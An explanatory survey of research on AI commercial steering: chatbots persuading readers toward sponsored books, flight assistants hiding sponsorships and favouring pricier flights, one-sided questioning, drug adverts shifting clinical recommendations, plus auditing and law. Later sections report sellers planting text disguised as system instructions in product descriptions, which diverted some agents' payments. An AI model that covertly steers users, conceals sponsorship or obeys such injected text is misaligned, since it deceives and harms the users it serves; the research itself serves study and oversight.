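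Researchers can measure steering by choosing at random which products are sponsored and checking how much more often people choose products when they are sponsored. This measures the shift in choices but not the harm to users. In the purchase example, the commission-maximising rule raises purchases from 30% to 60% and leaves the average user 0.3 worse off. But if two products suited the user equally well at the same price, an adviser could send every sale to the sponsor without making the user worse off.

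### An experiment with 2,012 readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

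One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups received no notice, one saw an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one used a chatbot that was also instructed to hide its intent. The chatbots ran on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

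| Shopping tool | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

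Placement alone had little effect. With search, the rate of sponsored choices was not significantly above chance. With the neutral chatbot, it was above chance but not significantly higher than with search. The experiment had enough participants to detect differences of about 10 points, so moving from search to chat could still have a smaller effect. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by another 34 points. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

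Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. But even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored choices far more common than with the neutral chatbot.

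Participants who reported bias named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The score was low because most people noticed nothing. It is harder to interpret in the labelled group, because someone who saw which books were labelled as sponsored but didn't think the chatbot was biased would also have scored zero.

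A covertly persuasive chatbot sells less than an openly persuasive one, but a company worried about its reputation might still prefer it. The covert chatbot led 14 percentage points more people to sponsored books than a neutral one did, and fewer than 15% of its users reported any bias.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people who had been steered would otherwise have taken the cash more often. The evidence for this is thin. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants took the dollar, so few of them can have cared much about their choice. The offer also didn't test whether they would have preferred a different book.

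The experimenters then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book hardly changed in the search group but fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they had apparently not learned everything they cared about from them.

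### Talking down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also compared how the openly persuasive chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, and appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare.

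Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Superlatives had no such association, probably because nearly every conversation contained them. These are only associations, since the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each reader. But they suggest one reason labels did so little, which is that readers don't learn from a label on the sponsored book that the chatbot has undersold the other four.

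Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, simpler experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, which was instructed to favour one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. About 61% noticed the attempt to steer them, far more than in the book experiment, perhaps because a bias is easier to spot with only two products. Steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed.

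Both experiments involved a single session and low stakes. People may be more careful when they buy a laptop or a pension, and they may learn to distrust an assistant over time. But real advertisers can match products to users instead of sponsoring them at random, which would make persuasion easier and might also make the purchase less harmful.

### Will a model steer when a company asks?

The experimenters told these chatbots to promote products, but a model could in principle resist such an instruction when it conflicts with the user's interests. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do. Each of 23 models acted as a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the user doesn't see) that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar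 one at roughly half the price.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models were more likely to recommend the expensive flight to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When a user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time.

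Wu and colleagues found that the models steered users by omission, and found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. When the models brought up a sponsored flight, they hid the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, on average across models. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often among the leading models, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it did bring one up.

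These results show what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors, but not that any company asks this. All the models in the study now have successors.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten newer open-weight models (which anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message.

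| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the sponsored flight was always more expensive, so a model that picked the cheapest acceptable flight could hardly recommend it. The request to ignore sponsors worked almost as well, and it is a better test because it doesn't mention price. Neither request would help much where quality is hard to compare, and a user has to suspect steering before making either one.

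Maier and colleagues were more worried by a case in which the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. Someone who urgently needs money is unlikely to ask for a comparison of options. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations and the OpenAI models in 200 of 200. The counts came from a keyword search that included negative mentions, though a manual check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare.

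In a version of the replication that stated the commission, raising it from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model followed an instruction to favour sponsors and adjusted mainly to what the user could afford, unlike an adviser that earns the commission itself. The company's interest reaches the user through that instruction, so the self-interested party in the purchase example is the company that writes it.

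### Steering through questions, commissions and context

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks before making a recommendation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9 on one quality, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. A user puts 68% of the weight on the first quality, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life, so A is worth 0.76 to them and B only 0.52. If B is the sponsor's product, the assistant can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends B.

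Li tested this with simulated users. A questioner asked each user one question, and a separate recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was then chose a product. After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, had no effect. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's raised the share to 70%. This change left the simulated user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

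An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said. The judge noticed the one-sided questions when asked about them separately, but an auditor who checked only whether the recommendation fitted the user's answers would miss this kind of steering. The cases are artificial, and Li doesn't claim that any real platform does this.

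Online travel agents have a plainer motive to steer, since hotels and airlines pay them different commissions. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a paired test that measures this steering. A simulated traveller sees the same holiday package twice, once with a sales message from a model that knows the commissions and once with a bare factual description, and the difference in acceptance is the measure of steering. Over 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 points when one model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another did. The smaller effect was significant only in a larger follow-up sample.

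Liu chose packages that travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect across all bookings would probably be smaller. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of commissions, because a message from a model can sell more packages than a list of facts even if the model isn't told about commissions. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to compare two messages from the same model, one written with commission information and one without.

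Adverts can also influence models' recommendations when nobody has instructed the models to promote a product. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues gave 12 models the same clinical cases with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advert placed just before them. Across 33 medical scenarios and more than 258,000 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advert and 35% without it. In four cases the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

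The adverts changed which of several reasonable drugs a model preferred, but they didn't make the models recommend more drugs that lacked evidence. When a model picked the advertised drug, it gave about half of the advert's claims as reasons, but it mentioned the advert in only 30% of its responses. A doctor reviewing one of these answers would have found nothing wrong with it, because the effect shows up only in a comparison of answers with and without the advert.

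### Adverts in ChatGPT

AI companies have been moving towards advertising. Google put adverts in the AI summaries on its desktop search pages in May 2025. OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and has since expanded them. Maier and colleagues cite reports that annualised revenue from the adverts reached about $100 million within six weeks. OpenAI pledges that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and says it labels them and keeps them separate.

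Part of OpenAI's case for adverts is that language models are expensive to run and adverts can pay for people who don't subscribe. The experiments also give some support to placing a labelled advert beside an independent answer. This format is closer to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment than to the persuasive one, and the neutral chatbot did no significantly better for sponsors than a search page. OpenAI could also damage its reputation by steering users towards sponsors, since some people in the persuasion groups gave up their books once they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

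Critics worry about how long such a separation can last. In the book experiment, a sponsor would have gained about 344 extra choices per 1,000 shoppers if the chatbot had persuaded shoppers instead of only placing the sponsored books first. A company that needs revenue would be strongly tempted by that gain, especially as most users wouldn't notice the change. Wu and colleagues argue that present models are poorly equipped to handle these conflicts, and that each model needs its own tests before it carries adverts because behaviour varies so much between models.

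The pledge also covers only ChatGPT's answers. A company could keep it and still have ChatGPT ask more questions about shopping or prolong conversations on topics that attract advertisers.

### What evidence would verify the pledge

Adverts could influence an answer in several ways, and no single check would detect them all. The most direct is an instruction to favour sponsors, which an auditor could find by reading the system prompts in use. But a company can also steer answers without instructions, which reading the prompts would not reveal. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method that blends adverts into a model's text by adjusting the probabilities of the next words as it writes.

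The advert itself may also reach the model, as in the drug study. This could happen by accident, for example if the software kept the advert in the conversation history that the model reads before replying. OpenAI could prevent this by withholding adverts from the model, and an auditor could confirm that from the logs, but ChatGPT would then give a less useful reply to a user who asked about an advert on the screen.

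The best evidence of how adverts affect answers would come from a randomised comparison. OpenAI could randomly show adverts to some users and not to others who ask similar questions, and an outside auditor could compare how often the answers favour the advertisers. If the true rates were 35% and 48%, as in the drug study, about 220 independent answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rates of 35% and 38% would require about 4,000 in each group. ChatGPT has more than enough users for either test, but an auditor asking questions by hand would struggle to detect the smaller difference.

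Such a comparison would miss any influence that came through training. If OpenAI trained a model partly on advertising revenue, the model might favour advertisers whether or not an advert was on the screen, and both groups would get the same biased answers. An auditor could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts to advertise, and compare the change with that for similar companies that don't advertise. The auditor would also need to know what rewards OpenAI used in training.

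Ordinary quality scores can miss commercial steering. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting a chatbot to serve adverts lowered its performance by only about 2% on some benchmarks. *AdSteer* claims that its method removes the conflict between sponsored content and answer quality. Such benchmarks measure whether an answer is useful and well written, and an answer can be both while recommending the second-best product.

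Auditors also have to check their own measurement tools. Maier and colleagues used three AI judges to classify the same flight recommendations, and the share they counted as sponsored ranged from 47% to 71%. In an early version, a judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the measured rate fell to 4.7%. Such a software error could make a model look honest in a company's published figures. An audit report should therefore include the code, the judge and the raw answers as well as the headline rate.

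### How the remedies compare

Labels are still useful, because users can't allow for a sponsor they don't know about. But they suit separate adverts better than biased recommendations. Liu points out that when an assistant condenses ten options into one sentence of advice, there is no separate item to label. Even in the book experiment, where sponsored books were labelled, more than half of the participants chose one.

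Separating the recommendation from the advertising has better support, since the instruction to persuade caused most of the effect in that experiment. Salvi and colleagues suggest making this separation mandatory. Hiding sponsors' names from the component that makes the final choice would not be enough, because Li's recommender was never given the sponsor's identity and still passed on the bias in the question. A strict rule would also keep advertising data out of the questions, the product search and the training rewards.

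Regulators could instead forbid particular tactics, as Salvi and colleagues also suggest. An auditor can easily count words and caveats, but the covert chatbot cut the gap in length between sponsored and other descriptions from 67 words to 29 and still led 41% of people to sponsored books. A rule against the most visible tactics would push companies towards less visible ones.

Paired tests avoid this problem because they measure the result, not the tactic. They work best on a live service with its real instructions, and they have to be frequent because a company can change those instructions quickly. Surprise tests would be better, since a company that knew when a test was coming could switch the steering off. The company would have to give auditors access or let them pose as ordinary users.

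A *duty of loyalty* would require the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own, as the law requires of trustees and lawyers. The company couldn't meet that duty just by telling the model to be loyal. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In the replication, the same kind of instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 45% to 26%. To be workable, the duty would have to apply to what the assistant recommends, and enforcing it would require paired tests.

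The penalty also has to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose the platform in the purchase example earns 1 on each unsuitable sale and an auditor detects one such sale in ten. The fine per detected sale must then exceed 10 to deter the platform. It would be hard to prove that any one sale was disloyal, because the product might have suited the user anyway. A regulator would therefore probably have to base fines on the rate of steering across many conversations.

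Maier and colleagues put more faith in users and markets. They argue that schools could teach people to ask for comparison tables, and that comparison sites will limit how much sponsors can overcharge, as they did for air fares. This is plausible for flights, where price is most of what matters, but less so for medicines or financial advice. They accept that neither remedy would protect the borrower in distress.

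### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

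The covert chatbot in the book experiment would probably meet every part of this test except the last, because buying the wrong novel does little harm. Steering a person in financial distress towards a payday loan comes much closer. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Most commercial steering does little harm to each user and falls outside both bans, even if the total harm is large.

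Recital 29 of the Act says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. This is narrower than Werner and colleagues' 2024 claim that the Act excludes advertising, because it does not protect advertising that breaks consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for instance, prohibits search results that hide paid adverts or payments for a higher ranking. An assistant that answers a shopping query with an undisclosed paid recommendation is doing something very similar.

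The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, which doesn't describe a private chatbot conversation well. The search engine category fits ChatGPT better, at least when it searches the web. The European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated search engine must carry out yearly risk assessments, undergo independent audits, keep a public archive of adverts and give approved researchers access to data. The audits and data access matter more for the independence pledge than the ban on manipulative design does, because they could let outsiders run the tests described above.

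In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the Commission's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and leaving out a fact can be enough. Wu and colleagues note that this covers rankings that look objective but depend on payment. They suggest that the undisclosed sponsorships in their tests could break this rule if a company deployed such an assistant. The law doesn't set a standard for how prominent a disclosure in the middle of a conversation has to be. Werner and colleagues call for guidance like the letter the Commission sent to search engines in 2002, when it was unclear how they should mark paid results.

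Section 5 also gives OpenAI's pledge some legal force. If adverts influenced ChatGPT's answers, the statement that they don't would be a false claim to consumers, and the Commission could act on it without a new law on AI. A public promise is so closer to the binding commitment in the theory than a private policy would be. The Commission would still have to prove the influence. Liu observes that the rules in Europe, the United States and China all prohibit such manipulation but don't set out a test for it.

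## AI agents that act for users, and their effects on society

An assistant that only gives advice affects the decisions of the person who asked. Once it also writes letters, places orders and bargains, other people respond to what it does, and many of them will have their own AI systems.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) adds AI systems to an ordinary game, in which several players with different information choose actions that affect one another. Before acting, each player can consult an AI that has its own information and its own payoff. Consulting the AI takes time or other resources, and the player can ignore the answer. The AI's payoff depends on the facts and the conversation but not on what happens afterwards, because a deployed system usually has access only to its conversations with the user. The commission-earning adviser, by contrast, gains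 only if the user buys.

### Cheaper letters, fewer jobs

An unbiased AI can leave its user worse off by changing how others respond. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, a professor knows whether a student is strong or typical, but an employer sees only the professor's letter. The two types of student are equally likely. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers the professor's utility by 4, while a weak letter takes no effort. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

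In the equilibrium where letters carry information, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of strong letters then describe strong students, so the employer's expected gain from hiring is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, and it is willing to hire some of the time. It hires after 2/3 of strong letters. At that rate, a strong letter for a typical student gives the professor an expected gain of 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0, so the professor has no reason to write more of them.

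Now suppose an AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1. If the employer kept hiring as before, the professor would write strong letters for everyone. The professor is indifferent again only if the employer hires after 1/6 of strong letters, since 6 × 1/6 − 1 = 0.

| | Strong letter costs 4 | Strong letter costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student's chance of a job | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Typical student's chance of a job | 1/3 | 1/12 |
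| Professor's average payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Employer's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

The professor would do better by promising to write every letter by hand, but the employer couldn't check. The example assumes that only effort makes a letter believable. A professor who could attach the student's exam results would not have this problem.

In another example, developers reward an AI for seeming helpful during the conversation. A user can keep a safe product worth 0 or buy one with two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The new product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The AI can mention only one feature, must be accurate, and gets more reward the better its message makes the user's prospects look. It therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one. A rational user who hears about a good feature learns only that the features aren't both bad, so buying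 is worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 on average and the advice is worthless. If the AI instead mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, the user would buy only when both features were good and would gain 0.5 on average.

### Why a user might mislead a loyal agent

Users have a reason to misstate their preferences to an agent whose objectives differ from theirs. Immorlica and colleagues describe an assistant that plays down humour in emails. Suppose a funny email is worth 0.72 to the user and a professional one 0.69, but the assistant deducts 0.2 from the value of the funny one and therefore writes the professional one. The user can get the funny email by claiming a much stronger taste for humour. But exaggerating backfires if the assistant can also write an email that is fully professional and fairly funny, worth 1.05 to the user. The user then gets a mediocre mixture worth 0.94 instead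 of the better email that an honest request would have produced.

A loyal agent removes this reason for lying, but the user may still lie to influence the other side. Suppose the traders in Myerson's example use agents that pass on the values they are told and trade at the midpoint. The seller who values the object at $0 still gains by claiming $80. The agent's loyalty doesn't change this, because the extra money comes from the buyer.

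A shrewder agent could let its user be honest and make the false claim itself, but then the agents would lie to each other. If the agent of a buyer who values the object at $100 also lied, it would offer at most $20 while the seller's agent demanded at least $80, and a trade worth $100 would fall through.

Some agents also bargain less when they have more to spend. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that buyer agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept any offer within budget. Agents with lower budgets pushed for better prices, and average price reductions differed by nearly 9% between the highest and lowest budgets. A user might therefore save money by understating their budget, even to an agent that acts only in their interest, but they would risk missing a purchase they would have wanted.

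### A mediator for everyone

A mediator that advises all the agents at once could prevent some of these failures. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) study a mediator that takes a report from each party and recommends a plan to each, much as a routing app does for drivers. It can't make or collect payments. As with the biased shopping agent that lied and then bought everything, the designer has to check whether a party could gain by combining a false report with disobedience. Each party must also want to take part, so Guresti and colleagues compare its payoff from joining with the most it could get by keeping its information private and responding to the plans the mediator gives everyone else.

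Suppose 60 drivers choose between a side road that always takes 60 minutes and a main road that takes one minute for every driver on it. Left alone, they all end up on the main road and spend 60 minutes. An app that sent 30 drivers down each road would cut the average to 45 minutes. But a driver sent to the side road could ignore the app and take the main road in 31 minutes, as could a driver who never opened it. If the app reserved the main road for people with urgent appointments, other drivers would falsely claim to have them.

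If the same people drive every day, the app can do better by having them alternate between the roads. If the scheme ends as soon as anyone disobeys, a driver who takes the main road on a side-road day saves 29 minutes that day but loses 30 the next, when everyone is back on the main road. This works only if the app can detect that someone disobeyed, and one driver's mistake ends the scheme for the other 59.

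Guresti and colleagues accept that a mediator without payments generally can't both maximize the total payoff and remove every incentive to cheat, so they train a neural network to balance the two goals. In simulated games that included lane changing and traffic congestion, total payoffs were competitive with those from methods that train agents to cooperate, and the parties had less to gain by cheating. The method needs a simulator of the situation, which a designer would have for some traffic problems but rarely for a market.

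### Agents that buy and bargain

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to see how agents manage on their own. Up to 100 customers and up to 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, each had an agent. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Its task was to find the cheapest business that met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. A customer who paid the average price of $11 therefore gained $11 if the order was right and lost $11 if it wasn't.

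When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible overall result for customers. Results were worse with ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements. The main advantage of such markets is that an agent can ask about parking or seating with almost no effort.

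Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the restaurant list grew from 3 to 100, the total payoff fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. This doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but if they differ, a business can gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this tendency explains part of the harm from long lists, because agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor offer first. The market's designer could remove the advantage of replying first, without changing the agents, by holding all offers back until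 a deadline.

The experiment used artificial customers and businesses, and newer models have replaced most of the models it tested. Opening offers still mattered in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which reports that higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and that prices were lower on average when the buyer made the first offer.

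Training can change this behaviour. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller agent faced three buyers who opened with similar low bids. It pursued the buyer with the slightly higher bid of $10.50, never spoke to another with a much larger budget, and captured 1.5% of the available gains. After training, the agent quoted its list price to all three buyers, saw which one raised its bid most, and held out for $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the gains and left the buyer the rest. The two transcripts are illustrations rather than averages, but they suggest that a user whose agent bargains badly could lose a lot to a seller with a better one.

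How the gains are divided also depends on what people tell their agents to do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports on 2,160 supply-chain negotiations across nine models. Buyers and sellers were given different prompts, so the paper treats the resulting shares as behaviour under those prompts, not as a measure of the models' own bias.

### Sellers who write for the model

A seller can also influence an agent through the text of a product description, without paying the platform. Bansal and colleagues tried fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

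Platforms can block disguised instructions, but ordinary marketing language is harder to police. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested how GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash choose from lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When the ratings, prices and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. In a direct comparison, however, a rating less than 0.1 stars higher was enough for an unknown brand to win half the time.

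Chu and Hou then kept the products identical and added a claim of clinical evidence, such as an invented peer-reviewed trial, to an unknown brand's description. That brand won 73% of direct comparisons, up from about 4%. The rate was 55% with Claude, 69% with GPT and 99% with Gemini. Claims of limited stock raised the overall rate only to 12%. More aggressive claims of evidence raised GPT's rate further but cut Claude's to 9%.

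The shoppers in these tests lost nothing because the products were the same. Shoppers would be harmed if a false claim outweighed a real difference between products. Chu and Hou estimate that the invented evidence was worth as much as 0.17 stars or a 15% price cut, so a shopper could get a somewhat worse product or pay noticeably more for an equal one.

The advantage shrinks as more sellers copy the method. In the next experiment, between one and nine of the unknown brands made claims of evidence, while the well-known brand always had a neutral description. The last column shows the remaining recommendations divided equally among the brands making claims.

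| Unknown brands making claims | Share for the well-known brand | Share for each brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Unknown brands that made no claims got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Chu and Hou compare the contest to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit their numbers, because each unknown brand would get nothing if none of them made claims, so they are slightly better off at 0.7%. If the text cost more to write and test than that gain was worth, some of them would drop out. The result looks more like a market that newcomers keep entering until the gain is almost gone.

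Brands that start with equal shares would face a true dilemma. Suppose ten equally well-known brands each get 10% of recommendations. Any one of them could gain by adding claims to its description, but if all ten do so, each is back at 10% and has paid for the text. The descriptions are then no more informative to the shopper than before, and less reliable if the brands invented their evidence.

These tests listed the products in the prompt, while a live assistant first has to find them. When Chu and Hou added a simple retrieval step that passed on only five of the ten products, the well-known brand never reached the model. The tests of marketing language also covered only skincare, where buyers find quality hard to judge. Platforms could reduce the problem by checking claims of evidence before showing them to the model. A verified claim is closer to disclosure than to cheap talk, so an honest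 seller could gain from it, and not every rival could copy it.

### Why people accept the default

Many people may end up with similar work because explaining what they want takes effort, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who differ in taste. The AI has information about how tastes vary across the population but not about what a particular user wants. Each user decides how precisely to describe their taste, and the AI combines the description with the population average.

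Let d be the distance between the user's taste and the average, in standard deviations, and let w be the weight that the AI gives to the average. A precise description makes w small. The user's expected loss is

w²d² + w(1 − w) + (λ/2) ln(1/w).

The first term is the pull towards the average, the second is the error from an imprecise description, and the third is the effort of describing, weighted by λ. A user who says nothing has w = 1, gets the default and loses d².

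Suppose people want summaries of different lengths, with an average of 500 words and a standard deviation of 100, and λ is 1. A user does best to say nothing when d is below √(3/4), or about 0.87. About 61% of users want a length within 87 words of the average, and they accept the 500-word default. A user who wants 700 words makes the effort to communicate, chooses w = 0.22 and gets 657 words on average. Summary lengths end up with a standard deviation of about 73 words instead of 100.

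Work changes most for users with moderately unusual tastes. Someone who wants 580 words gets 500, a loss of 80, while the user who wanted 700 loses 43 on average. Users with very unusual tastes may do the work themselves. If the effort of writing the summary counts as 1.2 in the same units, a user who wants 800 words writes it without the AI.

A bias in the default spreads in the same way. If a developer moved the default length from 500 to 510 words, most users would accept the change. Castro and colleagues show that such a small shift barely changes users' average loss, because the users it suits gain nearly as much as the others lose. Few users would have reason to complain, even though the shift would change what they produce as a group.

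The convergence can get worse if developers train the next model on these outputs. Castro and colleagues prove that all outputs eventually become identical if everyone uses the AI, λ stays fixed, and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be. This doesn't happen if some people work without the AI. In a simulation where tastes started with a variance of 1, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people to each round of training kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 0.05 when the added work came from the middle 50%.

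Some experimental evidence supports convergence. Castro and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that help from generative AI made short stories more creative but also more alike. The retraining spiral is a theoretical result that assumes one AI serves everyone. The model also treats users as rational, so they accept the default only when the effort it saves them outweighs the mismatch. Society still loses because variety has a benefit that users' payoffs leave out. Saved preferences and better interfaces lower λ, which brings outputs closer to what users want.

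### Shared mistakes

Users who rely on the same adviser can also make the same errors. Suppose three doctors each diagnose a patient correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three copy one AI that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time. A patient who asks two of the doctors gets two wrong answers in 4% of cases if the doctors work separately and in 20% if they both copy the AI.

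In the second case, the patient learns nothing from the doctors' agreement, but may not realize this. Measuring one doctor's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because each doctor is as accurate as before.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In Chu and Hou's first experiment, models from three companies all chose the same well-known brand every time. The choice was harmless because the products were identical, but it shows how closely the models' defaults can agree. Castro and colleagues also cite Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who found that systems built on the same data or models tend to produce similar outcomes.

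A shared adviser can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. An AI that is right 92% of the time is more accurate than the majority vote of three independent doctors. A developer can also correct an error for all users at once, if somebody notices it. Having doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's would preserve some independent evidence and make such errors easier to find.

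### Political persuasion

Shared defaults matter more when the subject is politics. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with a biased language model influenced both the opinions people expressed and the views they held. This can happen even if nobody intends to persuade the writer. A single biased default pushes all users in the same direction, unlike flattery, which pushes users with opposite hopes apart.

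Deliberate persuasion is a separate concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

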